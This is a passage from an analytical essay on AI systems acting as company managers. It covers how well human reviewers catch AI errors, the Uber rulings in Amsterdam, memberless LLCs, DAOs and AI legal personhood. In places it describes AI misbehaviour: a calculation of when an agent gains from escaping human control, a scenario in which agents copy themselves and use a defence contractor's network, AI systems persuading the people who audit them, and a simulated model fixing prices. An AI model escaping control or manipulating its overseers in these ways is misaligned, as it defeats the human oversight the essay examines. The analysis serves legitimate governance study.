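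Experts seem to do better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts judging tissue samples dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. In another 29 assessments, the advice corrected a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets' training didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

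Frequent disagreement with an AI system doesn't prove that a reviewer is in control. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice 55% of the time and overruled the AI no more often when it was biased. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

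The best evidence for human review comes from the Los Angeles project. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review court files, some with an AI assistant that recommended a finding on each requirement and cited the relevant page. Those with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster, and they caught most of its mistakes. They also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, more than double what the court's own staff get.

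These students were also 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant working alone on six of the seven requirements, but less accurate on the seventh. So the AI generally improved the humans' work more than the humans improved the AI's. This still supports having a human reviewer, but the benefit is modest for a safeguard that so many laws depend on.

None of these experiments followed managers through months of approving an AI system's decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that little research covers what overseers do at work. Managers know their business better than participants know an experimental task, but they may also become less attentive after a long run of good recommendations.

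### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also overrule good advice. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. This corrects 15 errors and leaves 35, but it also turns 19 good recommendations into bad decisions. The organization ends up with 54 errors, four more than without review.

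| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer reverses 30% of wrong and 2% of right advice | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Reviewer reverses 60% of wrong and 2% of right advice | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer reverses 60% of wrong and 0.5% of right advice | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Better AI with 10 wrong recommendations, no review | 10 | 0 | 10 |
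| Better AI, reviewer reverses 30% of wrong and 2% of right advice | 7 | 20 | 27 |

Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. With the better AI system, that figure rises to 99. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people were about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With payment and feedback, the ratio was about five. These results don't transfer directly to a company, because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but they suggest a ratio of 19 would be hard to reach.

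Counting all errors equally can make review look worse than it is. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are dismissals, and wrongly dismissing someone does ten units of harm, while keeping someone who should have gone does one. Without review, the 50 wrongful dismissals do 500 units of harm. With the weaker reviewer, 35 wrongful dismissals and 19 people wrongly kept do 369. This is a good argument for requiring review of dismissals but not of every stock order, where the two kinds of error may do about the same harm.

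Reviewers' mistakes are sometimes harmful, though. Green reports that American judges have often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that many have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some required human discretion, and some called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, and that they do further harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt. If officials trust an algorithm only because people will often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

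Green's criticism is strongest for tools that give an official only a score. A recommendation that cites its evidence is easier to check, as the Los Angeles students showed. But the criticism applies well to a company that buys an unreliable AI manager and points to the human who signs off on its decisions.

### AI systems that argue their case

A reviewer who questions an AI system about its advice also gives it a chance to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, mostly about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also increased charitable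 donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

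Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI as possible targets of persuasion but didn't test any. Their participants were answering an online survey and had no responsibility for the outcome, whereas a director might be more suspicious. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for approvals than for elections, because a director may sign a contract within hours of the conversation.

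If a developer trains an AI system partly on whether users accept its proposals, the system may learn to be persuasive even if it has no hidden aim. A company could reduce this risk by limiting the system's argument for a proposal to one page and having somebody else write the argument against it.

### Blame without control

A human reviewer who rarely changes anything may be there mainly to take the blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

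After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed the operators. The operators had made mistakes, but they had misleading information from the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage in its pipes. Elish sees the same danger, that operators will be blamed for failures they only partly caused, in the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

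This weakens the argument that a ban on AI office-holders guarantees there will be somebody to punish. Punishing the bakery's managing director for a bad contract deters future mistakes only if she could have caught this one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. It links these conditions closely to moral responsibility. On that view, a person who lacks the power or the facts is not in control and cannot fairly be blamed.

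But somebody decided that the director should receive sixty contracts a day. If the board set that workload, or knew about it and did nothing, it would be fairer and more useful to hold the board responsible. A board can change the system, stop using it or hire more reviewers, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had no such options.

### The Amsterdam rulings

Courts can reject a human signature as proof of human control. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes how Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without contacting them personally, and the drivers lost much of their income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, which mattered because European data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision is solely automated.

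A lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it and ruled for drivers in three linked cases against Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs (Turner, 2023). The court found that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

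The drivers then had to go back to court to get that information. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers, and ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* gives the resulting bill. (ADCU is the drivers' union.)

The appeal court examined what the reviewers had done, so a company that wants its review to count now has a reason to give reviewers time and evidence. But the drivers had already lost their work, and most people in their position would not sue.

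### Why an answerable human may still help

Supporters of human office-holders can accept most of this evidence and still want a human in charge. Unlike the participants in the experiments, a director can replace the chatbot, demand a second opinion or postpone the decision, and a director who might be sued has a reason to do so. Andon Labs, for example, blocked Luna's doubtful hire by insisting on a reference check.

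Better organization can improve review even if people don't become much better at spotting errors. Suppose the company in the earlier example sends only its 100 riskiest recommendations to a reviewer, and these include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The reviewer now has ten times as long for each, reverses 30 of the 40, and mistakenly reverses one good recommendation. That leaves 21 errors instead of 54. This approach works only if the company can tell which recommendations are risky, and it shouldn't leave that choice to the AI system that made them.

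Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of check. Montagnani and Passador warn that the paperwork the EU's AI Act requires could turn oversight into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which records replace judgment. A director who fears a lawsuit may care more about having a signed checklist than about whether it catches anything. The reply is therefore convincing only if courts and regulators ask how well a check works, as the Amsterdam court began to do, and not just whether somebody carried it out.

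### Better checks

A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. If the bakery slipped 20 bad contracts a month into the director's pile and she rejected six, it could estimate that she catches about 30% of them. It could also track how many good contracts she rejects. Planted errors would give her the prompt feedback that helped participants in the experiments, but somebody would have to withdraw any she missed before they took effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in reviewers' training. It also recommends that reviewers know they may overrule the system, see how confident it is, and not suffer in their careers for slowing things down.

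Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The AI's explanations also help if checking them is easier than doing the task, but otherwise they can make people trust wrong advice more. Having reviewers decide first takes up much of the time the company hoped to save, so it would make most sense for a random sample of routine decisions and for all of the most serious ones.

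Before a government agency adopted an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that any human review works, and then to get public approval. A company could similarly test an AI system and its reviewers together, privately, before giving the system any authority.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI systems themselves should require informed approval. Developers would train a system to ask a human before any consequential act, such as making a large payment or firing somebody. Before accepting an "OK", the system would have to teach the person the background, explain the benefits and drawbacks, and perhaps quiz them on their understanding. Schulman thinks developers could start now, since asking for approval would also help protect users from phishing.

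Schulman expects strong pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow companies down. He worries more that regulators would extend it to work that AI could safely do alone. He compares this to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them.

Another difficulty is that the system seeking approval would also be the teacher. If it left out the blocked aisles in the warehouse, the director could get full marks on the quiz and still approve unfair warnings. Somebody else should therefore write at least some of the questions, including ones that the system's own material doesn't answer. The lessons would also have to be rare, because sixty a day at 15 minutes each would take the bakery's managing director 15 hours.

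## Whether companies without human managers defeat a ban

The bakery's managing director may miss most of the bad contracts she signs, but a court can at least question her. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows a company with no humans in it. If so, people could use software to run a business without appointing an AI system to any position, so a ban on AI office-holders might never apply.

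### A company with no members

Bayern's argument is about the limited liability company, whose owners are called members. Its internal rules are in an operating agreement, a private contract that the company usually doesn't have to file with the state. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps, which a programmer with software that brokers cloud storage could follow like this:

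1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is entirely ordinary.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides. The uniform LLC act, a model text that many states have adopted, lets the agreement govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities".
3. She transfers the servers and the rights in the software to the company. LLCs can own both.
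4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but its decisions now count as the company's, so in practice it can buy, sell and sue. It doesn't have to be intelligent. The company must still obey the law and can be sued, so the software would need a way to hire a lawyer.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change this rule, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that agreements can't change. New York's default is 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets (Bayern 2019). Virginia has no default time limit and lets a company start without members. These provisions are meant to let lawyers form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one.

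Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not accept the fourth step. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company. Scherer thinks a court would reject as absurd a reading that leaves nobody in charge.

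Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules let a company continue for a time without members. This seems right, but a 90-day limit seems meant to give the company time to find a new member, and a judge might well refuse to let an agreement extend it to 900 years. Even then, the company wouldn't disappear immediately, because dissolution only begins the winding-up, in which somebody sells the assets and pays the debts. That can take years.

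No court is known to have ruled on a company set up this way. Bayern expects that any case would come late, after the software had done a lot of business. If the software had bought a house for $350,000 that was now worth $390,000, a judge who declared the company dissolved would still have to decide who got the house. It's unclear who could sue, since neighbours who dislike living next to a software-owned house haven't obviously suffered a legal wrong.

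#### Members without power

Requiring every company to have a member would not solve the problem, because the programmer could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Corporation statutes stop companies from voting shares in this kind of circle, but LLC statutes typically don't.

A company could also keep human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that can't be changed unless 990 of them consent. Twenty promise in advance to vote no on everything. At most 980 can then vote yes, so the agreement can't be changed and the software stays in charge.

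### Competition between jurisdictions

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, largely accepts Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. LoPucki expects software-controlled companies to be most successful in crime, because nobody can imprison software and a company gives it a respectable identity. Bayern has pointed out that legislatures could amend their LLC statutes. LoPucki doubts this would work, because states and countries compete for registration fees and a company can register in one place and operate in another.

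The law of the place where a company is registered decides who may run it, so a programmer could escape an Ohio ban on software-run companies by registering in Virginia, and still do business in Ohio. If Virginia then banned them too, the software could form a new company elsewhere, sell it all the old company's assets and dissolve the old company, without moving any servers. Europe has a similar rule. In 1999 the European Court of Justice held that a company registered in Britain could do all its business in Denmark, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish rules.

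LoPucki also examined company forms in eight places outside the United States, including Germany, Japan, India and the Cayman Islands. None allowed a company without members, so American law was unusually permissive. But all eight let another company be the member, so an American company with no members might own a foreign one. Five required a human representative, though in most of those the owner could hire, instruct and replace that person at will. In an Indian limited liability partnership, for example, the required humans file documents and pay penalties.

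Wyoming, which wants to attract blockchain companies, is a good test of LoPucki's theory. Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming continues its nation leading crusade into crypto* (2024) reports that the state had passed about 30 cryptocurrency-friendly laws since 2019 and could become a hub for such companies, much as Delaware is for corporations. The theory predicts that such a state would keep loosening its rules, but Wyoming tightened its rules on algorithmic management in 2022.

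A more basic doubt is why anybody would take the fourth step, since the programmer would be giving away a business she could have kept. A well-documented example is hard to find eight years after LoPucki called such companies inevitable. That lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any software could have run a company in 2018, whereas Luna now runs a shop, though badly. A founder might also have reasons to give the business up, such as avoiding blame or setting up a charity that nobody can divert from its purpose.

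### Decentralized autonomous organizations

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, are much more common than memberless companies. A DAO keeps its money and its rules on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met. Members usually govern a DAO by voting with tokens, according to GGI, a network of professional firms. If token holders vote to pay a developer $50,000, a smart contract can make the payment without a treasurer.

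The word "autonomous" in "decentralized autonomous organization" (DAO) is misleading, because most DAOs have no directors but many human voters. An AI system could still take control of a DAO by holding enough tokens. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens with one vote each, and holders usually cast only 50,000 votes. An AI agent with 30,000 tokens, or 3% of the total, would cast 60% of those votes and win any majority vote at that turnout.

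There is little evidence of companies operating without human managers. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a legal exercise, not a working business, in which a student law clinic explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold its own membership interest. A forum essay, *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, discusses whether AI systems with a majority of the votes could elect another AI system as a DAO's administrator, but doesn't report a case.

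### Ooki and Lido

Many DAOs never registered as any kind of company. American courts have mostly held that the law still applies to them, though some of their members may have assumed otherwise.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, considered Ooki DAO's trading platform illegal. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without a charter. Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem* quotes the regulator's theory that anyone who voted with Ooki tokens had joined the group.

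Nobody came to court to defend Ooki, and in June 2023 the judge ruled against it by default. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared might have been admitting membership, and with it personal liability. According to the CFTC (2023), the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, fined it $643,542, banned it permanently from trading and ordered it to shut its website. The order also covered the outside firms that hosted the site and registered its name, so it could take effect even if no member cooperated. But a default judgment is a weak precedent, because nobody argued the other side.

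The Lido case did have defendants who contested the suit. Lido DAO pools people's ether, a cryptocurrency, and stakes it, which means locking it up to help run the Ethereum network in return for a reward. Andrew Samuels, who said he had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and several venture capital firms that had invested in it. In November 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claims against some of the firms. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), Samuels had sufficiently alleged that Lido was a general partnership, in which the firms had "meaningfully participated". This preliminary ruling didn't establish that the firms were partners or owed Samuels anything.

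In 2023 another California court had allowed a similar claim against people who allegedly held tokens in bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, after a phishing attack cost users their cryptocurrency. Proskauer's *DAO deemed general partnership in negligence suit over crypto hack* calls it apparently the first such ruling. General partners are each liable for all of the partnership's debts, so if a DAO lost $10 million of its users' money and a court treated its 2,000 token holders as partners, a holder with $500 of tokens could in principle owe the full $10 million.

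These cases make it less likely that a business can escape the law just by having no managers, but they depend on finding humans. If an AI agent had cast the deciding votes, a court would presumably look for whoever controlled the agent's tokens, and there may be no such person. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that property law has traditionally relied on tracing things to an owner, which is harder with AI systems that can copy themselves and earn their own money.

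### Wyoming's rule on human control

Wyoming offers DAOs a legal form that protects their members from this kind of liability. Its first statute, the 2021 *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, let a DAO register as a special kind of LLC and choose to be either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed". If the DAO was algorithmically managed, the statute gave management to the smart contract unless the company's own documents provided otherwise. That was probably the closest any American state had come to making software a manager by law.

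The legislature dropped the two categories a year later. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), the extent to which algorithms manage a DAO may now vary, but the founding documents must disclose it. Under Wyoming Statutes' *§ 17-31-109* (2026), management belongs to the members, or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts", so a smart contract can share in managing a DAO but can't manage it alone. Every smart contract the DAO uses must also be changeable.

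The most important change is to the rules on dissolution. Under *§ 17-31-114* of the Wyoming Statutes (2026), a DAO dissolves if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". It also dissolves if all its members withdraw, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) lets any interested party ask a court to order the dissolution, which at least partly answers the question of who could sue.

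This rule is better than a title ban in one respect, because it depends on who controls the organization rather than on anyone's title. But the section doesn't define control. A human who holds most of the tokens and can rewrite the code surely has it. The answer is much less clear for a holder with 1% of the votes, or for one who has approved every proposal from an AI adviser for three years. The rule also covers only LLCs that choose to register as DAOs, so the programmer could avoid it by forming an ordinary Wyoming LLC.

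In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit legal form for DAOs with at least 100 members, as Blockworks' *Wyoming passes law to give DAOs a nonprofit legal framework* (2024) reports. Members are not liable for the association's debts merely because they belong to it, and administrators carry out tasks at the members' direction. A bill to amend the form, the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026), would keep the 100-member minimum. It defines a member as a "person" without requiring a natural person, so companies could probably fill all 100 places, leaving the association with no human members.

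### Whether a title ban would reach them

The programmer signed an agreement that the company would act on her software's output, and then she left. She never appointed the software to any position that Ohio's bill would bar AI from holding, so on a narrow reading of the bill there is no appointment to void.

A court has more reason to read "similar role" broadly here than it would for the bakery, which already has a human manager. In the programmer's company, only the software could be the manager. But voiding the software's role would leave the company with no members, no manager and nobody authorized to close it down. A ban meant to cover such companies would have to name somebody, such as a court-appointed receiver, to take over the assets.

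Ohio's definition of AI might be broad enough to include a DAO's smart contract that only counts votes and pays the winner, even though this is not managing in any ordinary sense. Wyoming's statute lets smart contracts share in management, so an Ohio-style ban there would contradict existing law unless the legislature amended one or the other.

Either way, the ban would probably have little effect on companies registered outside Ohio. LoPucki notes that a state may set conditions on out-of-state companies that do business there, as long as it doesn't interfere with interstate commerce, but states seldom use this power to regulate how they are run. Ohio could use it to require every company operating in the state to have a human in control. Companies would find this requirement harder to avoid by reincorporating, though a company that sold only online might never need Ohio's permission.

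### Rules that might work better

#### A required human

A legislature could require every company to have a human manager or representative. This would prevent a founder from simply leaving without a human replacement, and it would give courts somebody to summon, but it would not ensure that the human controlled the company. LoPucki describes agencies that supply nominee directors, who may sign a power of attorney that lets someone else run the company. In Britain, which requires only one human director, software could appoint two companies as directors to outvote the human.

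Switzerland's rule is stronger because it gives the managing directors of an LLC duties that nobody can take away, including overall management of the company. But the members can generally dismiss directors they appointed. A law that also delayed such dismissals, or required a court to approve them, would make a human director harder to control.

#### Disclosure of owners

Disclosure would help investigators find the people behind a company, and a company that couldn't name a human owner would attract attention. But someone has to check what companies report. Delaware requires a corporation's annual report to list at least one director, yet LoPucki filed a 2016 report for a corporation with no directors, and the state accepted it.

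LoPucki also describes a test in which J.C. Sharman and other researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Congress passed an ownership-disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a founder who wants to stay hidden doesn't need to go abroad.

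#### Limits on bank accounts

A company needs somewhere to keep its money, and banks seem to be stricter than the firms that set companies up. In an earlier test, Sharman approached 54 of those firms, and 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of identity. Only two of the 17 would also supply an anonymous bank account. A rule that a company may have an account only if the bank has identified a human who controls the company would therefore stop many software-run companies, wherever they are registered.

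Sharman still opened an online account at one of the five largest American banks with a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. Cryptocurrency is a bigger gap, since a DAO can hold its treasury without a bank. The DAO would need a bank or an exchange to get dollars for rent or wages, so checks there would limit what it could do offline. But it could still buy computing power from a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency.

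#### Liability for the person who starts it

The law could also make whoever starts such a system personally liable for the harm it does, even after they resign. Because the person is liable, it matters less where the company is registered. Courts usually apply local law to an injury that happens locally, and the programmer can't escape a claim in Ohio by moving her company to Virginia. Ohio's bill may already do this, partly by accident, because it defines "owner" so loosely that the programmer would arguably still be one after giving the software away.

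| Rule | A founder who walks away | A founder who hides abroad | Main cost to honest businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required human | Stops them | Hires a nominee | Little, since most already comply |
| Owner disclosure | Exposes them if somebody checks | Registers where nobody asks | Paperwork and loss of privacy |
| Bank checks | Stops most of them | Uses cryptocurrency or a lax bank | Slower accounts, some wrongly refused |
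| Founder liability | Gives them a reason to stay and supervise | Works only if a court can find them and their assets | May deter people from starting useful projects |

Founder liability is the strongest deterrent to the fourth step, because the programmer gains nothing by leaving. The liability should end when another identifiable human takes over with the power to stop the software, or nobody could safely sell a business. The rule should also treat small investors differently from the founder. Ooki's voters stayed away from court because appearing might have made them liable, and a rule that made every token holder afraid to speak up would leave even fewer humans watching the software.

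Holding the founder liable doesn't help if the founder is dead, penniless or anonymous. The Ooki order suggests that a court can still order hosting firms and other suppliers within its reach to stop serving the business. But if the software can move to a host in another country within an hour, such an order will work only if courts there cooperate quickly. LoPucki wanted treaties that would let governments trace money across borders in real time, but doubted that they would come soon enough.

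## Whether legal personhood would make AI systems more accountable

Making founders liable for software-run companies fails when no court can reach the founder. According to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind call a system whose human principal has disappeared an "orphan AI". Some scholars would hold such a system itself accountable by making it, or a company built around it, a legal person. It would then own property that a court could take away.

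### Personhood and office

Rules requiring directors to be natural persons keep companies off many boards, and they would also keep off AI systems that were legal persons. An AI system can also do a lot of work, such as ordering the bakery chain's flour, without being a legal person. A legislature could therefore make AI systems legal persons but bar them from every board, or let them run companies without legal personhood.

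*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person. The law creates it, chooses its rights and can dissolve it. A human being is a natural person, whom the law recognizes rather than creates, and who has basic rights that a state may not simply withdraw. A company does not become a natural person, however many rights it gains. Alexander and colleagues would continue to treat today's AI systems as objects, though they think some future, very humanlike systems might fit better among natural persons.

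The debate about accountability mostly concerns the first kind. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes one theory in which personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties. Under that theory, a legislature could let an AI system own property and be a defendant without letting it vote or marry.

The law professor Lawrence Solum wrote about personhood for AI in 1992. In February 2017, a European Parliament resolution suggested that sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they caused. The proposal never became law. According to Brensing, it was vague about which robots would qualify and how the status would work, and industry opposed it. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use it to avoid liability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument most forcefully, and later proposals have had to address it.

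### Why an AI system might obey the law

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because this would give them a reason to obey the law. Their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what would happen if the law could punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee went on a killing spree. Walmart usually can't foresee such a crime, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. An AI agent may likewise take harmful actions that a careful user had no practical way to foresee.

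An AI agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, above all the computing power it runs on. If the law lets the agent own resources, a court can fine it, which leaves it less able to reach its goal. A competent agent would then avoid actions that lead to fines, even if it didn't care about the law. Owning property also gives the agent less to gain from stealing or escaping, since it can get what it needs by trading.

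Suppose an agent that can't own anything gets 10 units of computing power for its own goals, while one that can trade and save gets 100. Escaping human control would bring either agent 400 units if it worked and none if it failed. On average, the agent without property rights gains from trying to escape if its chance of success is above 2.5%, while the agent with them gains only if its chance is above 25%. Property rights therefore make escape less attractive, but they don't deter an agent that would probably succeed.

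The argument also depends on several assumptions. The agent's goal has to last, because a system that only has to hit a sales target by Friday loses nothing from a court judgment next year. The agent has to expect to be caught. Computing power has to be hard to get illegally. And the penalty has to fall on whatever made the decision, which is difficult when an agent can copy itself.

There is some evidence that AI systems respond to incentives. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation that lets readers watch language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. The model that fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulated vending business was also responding to an incentive, but one that did not encourage good behaviour. Remembering a penalty for months is harder than responding to one that somebody has just described, and Luna, the AI system running the San Francisco shop, forgot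 its own staff handbook.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the identification problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network. The July breach of Hugging Face, which followed coordination among many AI agents, makes the story more plausible.

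The law would have to trace an AI system's act to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. To deter the AI itself, the law would also have to work out which copies and models act together as one agent with one set of goals, which they call "thick" identity. They compare the second problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour.

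Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company is the legal person, and the AI systems inside it have no legal identity of their own. It would work like this:

1. A human sets up the A-corp and discloses that they own it. A change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whatever it signs with the key counts as the company's act, and the law ignores anything unsigned.
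3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions. One copy might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks a public registry, within a fraction of a second, to see whether a system has the authority it claims.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the company and its owner.

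The company couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that a junior AI system had gone beyond its job. As in other companies, its owners could lose only what they had invested unless a court pierced the corporate veil.

None of this reveals which AI systems share a goal, but Arbel and colleagues think nobody needs to know. If a manager gives full control to a system with different goals, that system will soon spend the company's money on those goals. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with systems it trusts and to give the rest narrow permissions. Companies that get this wrong run out of money, and the surviving companies increasingly behave like single agents with consistent aims.

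The tracing half of the proposal is convincing. Websites and banks already rely on similar technology, and a public spending limit would work much like the cap on the warehouse system's purchases. Tracing would be useful even if AI systems ignored penalties, because it leads investigators to a human.

The other half is more speculative. Bankruptcy removes companies that waste money, but a company that breaks the law without getting caught may do better than an honest competitor. A company's money also belongs to its human owner, who could take it all out as dividends, so a fine might matter much more to the owner than to the AI manager. Arbel and colleagues recognize this and suggest that owners might pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Many owners would presumably refuse to fund goals they hadn't chosen.

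Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A voluntary registry wouldn't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer would rather not know who they are dealing with. A lighter version of the requirement would apply only to risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

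The A-corp proposal is nearly the opposite of LoPucki's view that the law should keep algorithms from controlling companies. It would also conflict with a ban like Ohio's, because every A-corp is designed to have an AI manager.

### A human-controlled company above an AI-run one

Brensing, whose work belongs to a project on AI rights, proposes a two-company structure intended to work without new legislation. A human controls a holding company, which owns a second company and serves as its director. An AI system runs the second company's daily business, and that company signs contracts and owns assets in its own name. The holding company can veto the system's decisions or shut it down.

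The structure needs a country that lets companies serve as directors, so Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta. A pilot with a Cypriot company is in development.

In this design, the lower company is the legal person, the holding company is the director, and the AI system has only practical control. Because the AI system holds no office, a ban on AI office-holders would probably not affect it, at least on a narrow reading.

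The lower company's articles would forbid work on weapons and anything that violates human rights. The company would keep tamper-resistant logs of important decisions, publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. A crime or a serious security breach would automatically suspend the AI system's authority, while a lasting shortage of revenue would lead to a review. If the experiment ended, the holding company would take over, disclose what the system had done and distribute the remaining assets according to the company's stated purpose.

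Another clause would direct half the profits to research, legal work and political advocacy, partly for the possible recognition of AI systems. It is harder to defend because it would fund the kind of corporate influence on lawmaking that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

Brensing answers the liability-shield objection by making the holding company ultimately liable and noting that courts can pierce the corporate veil. But the holding company may also have little money. If the lower company has €50,000, the holding company has €10,000 and the damage comes to €2 million, the victims recover 3% of their losses unless a court makes the human pay. Compulsory insurance would protect them better. The veto is only as effective as its holder is attentive, so automatic suspension looks like the more valuable safeguard.

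### The case against AI persons

A developer could avoid paying for harm by transferring a risky product to an AI person with, say, $10,000 in the bank, leaving victims to sue the AI person instead. A statute could prevent this by keeping the developer liable for whatever the AI person can't pay, but then most of the compensation would come from the developer anyway. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, could achieve the same result without AI persons if combined with compulsory insurance. Personhood would add only a way to deter the AI system itself, so the case for it depends on whether that deterrence works.

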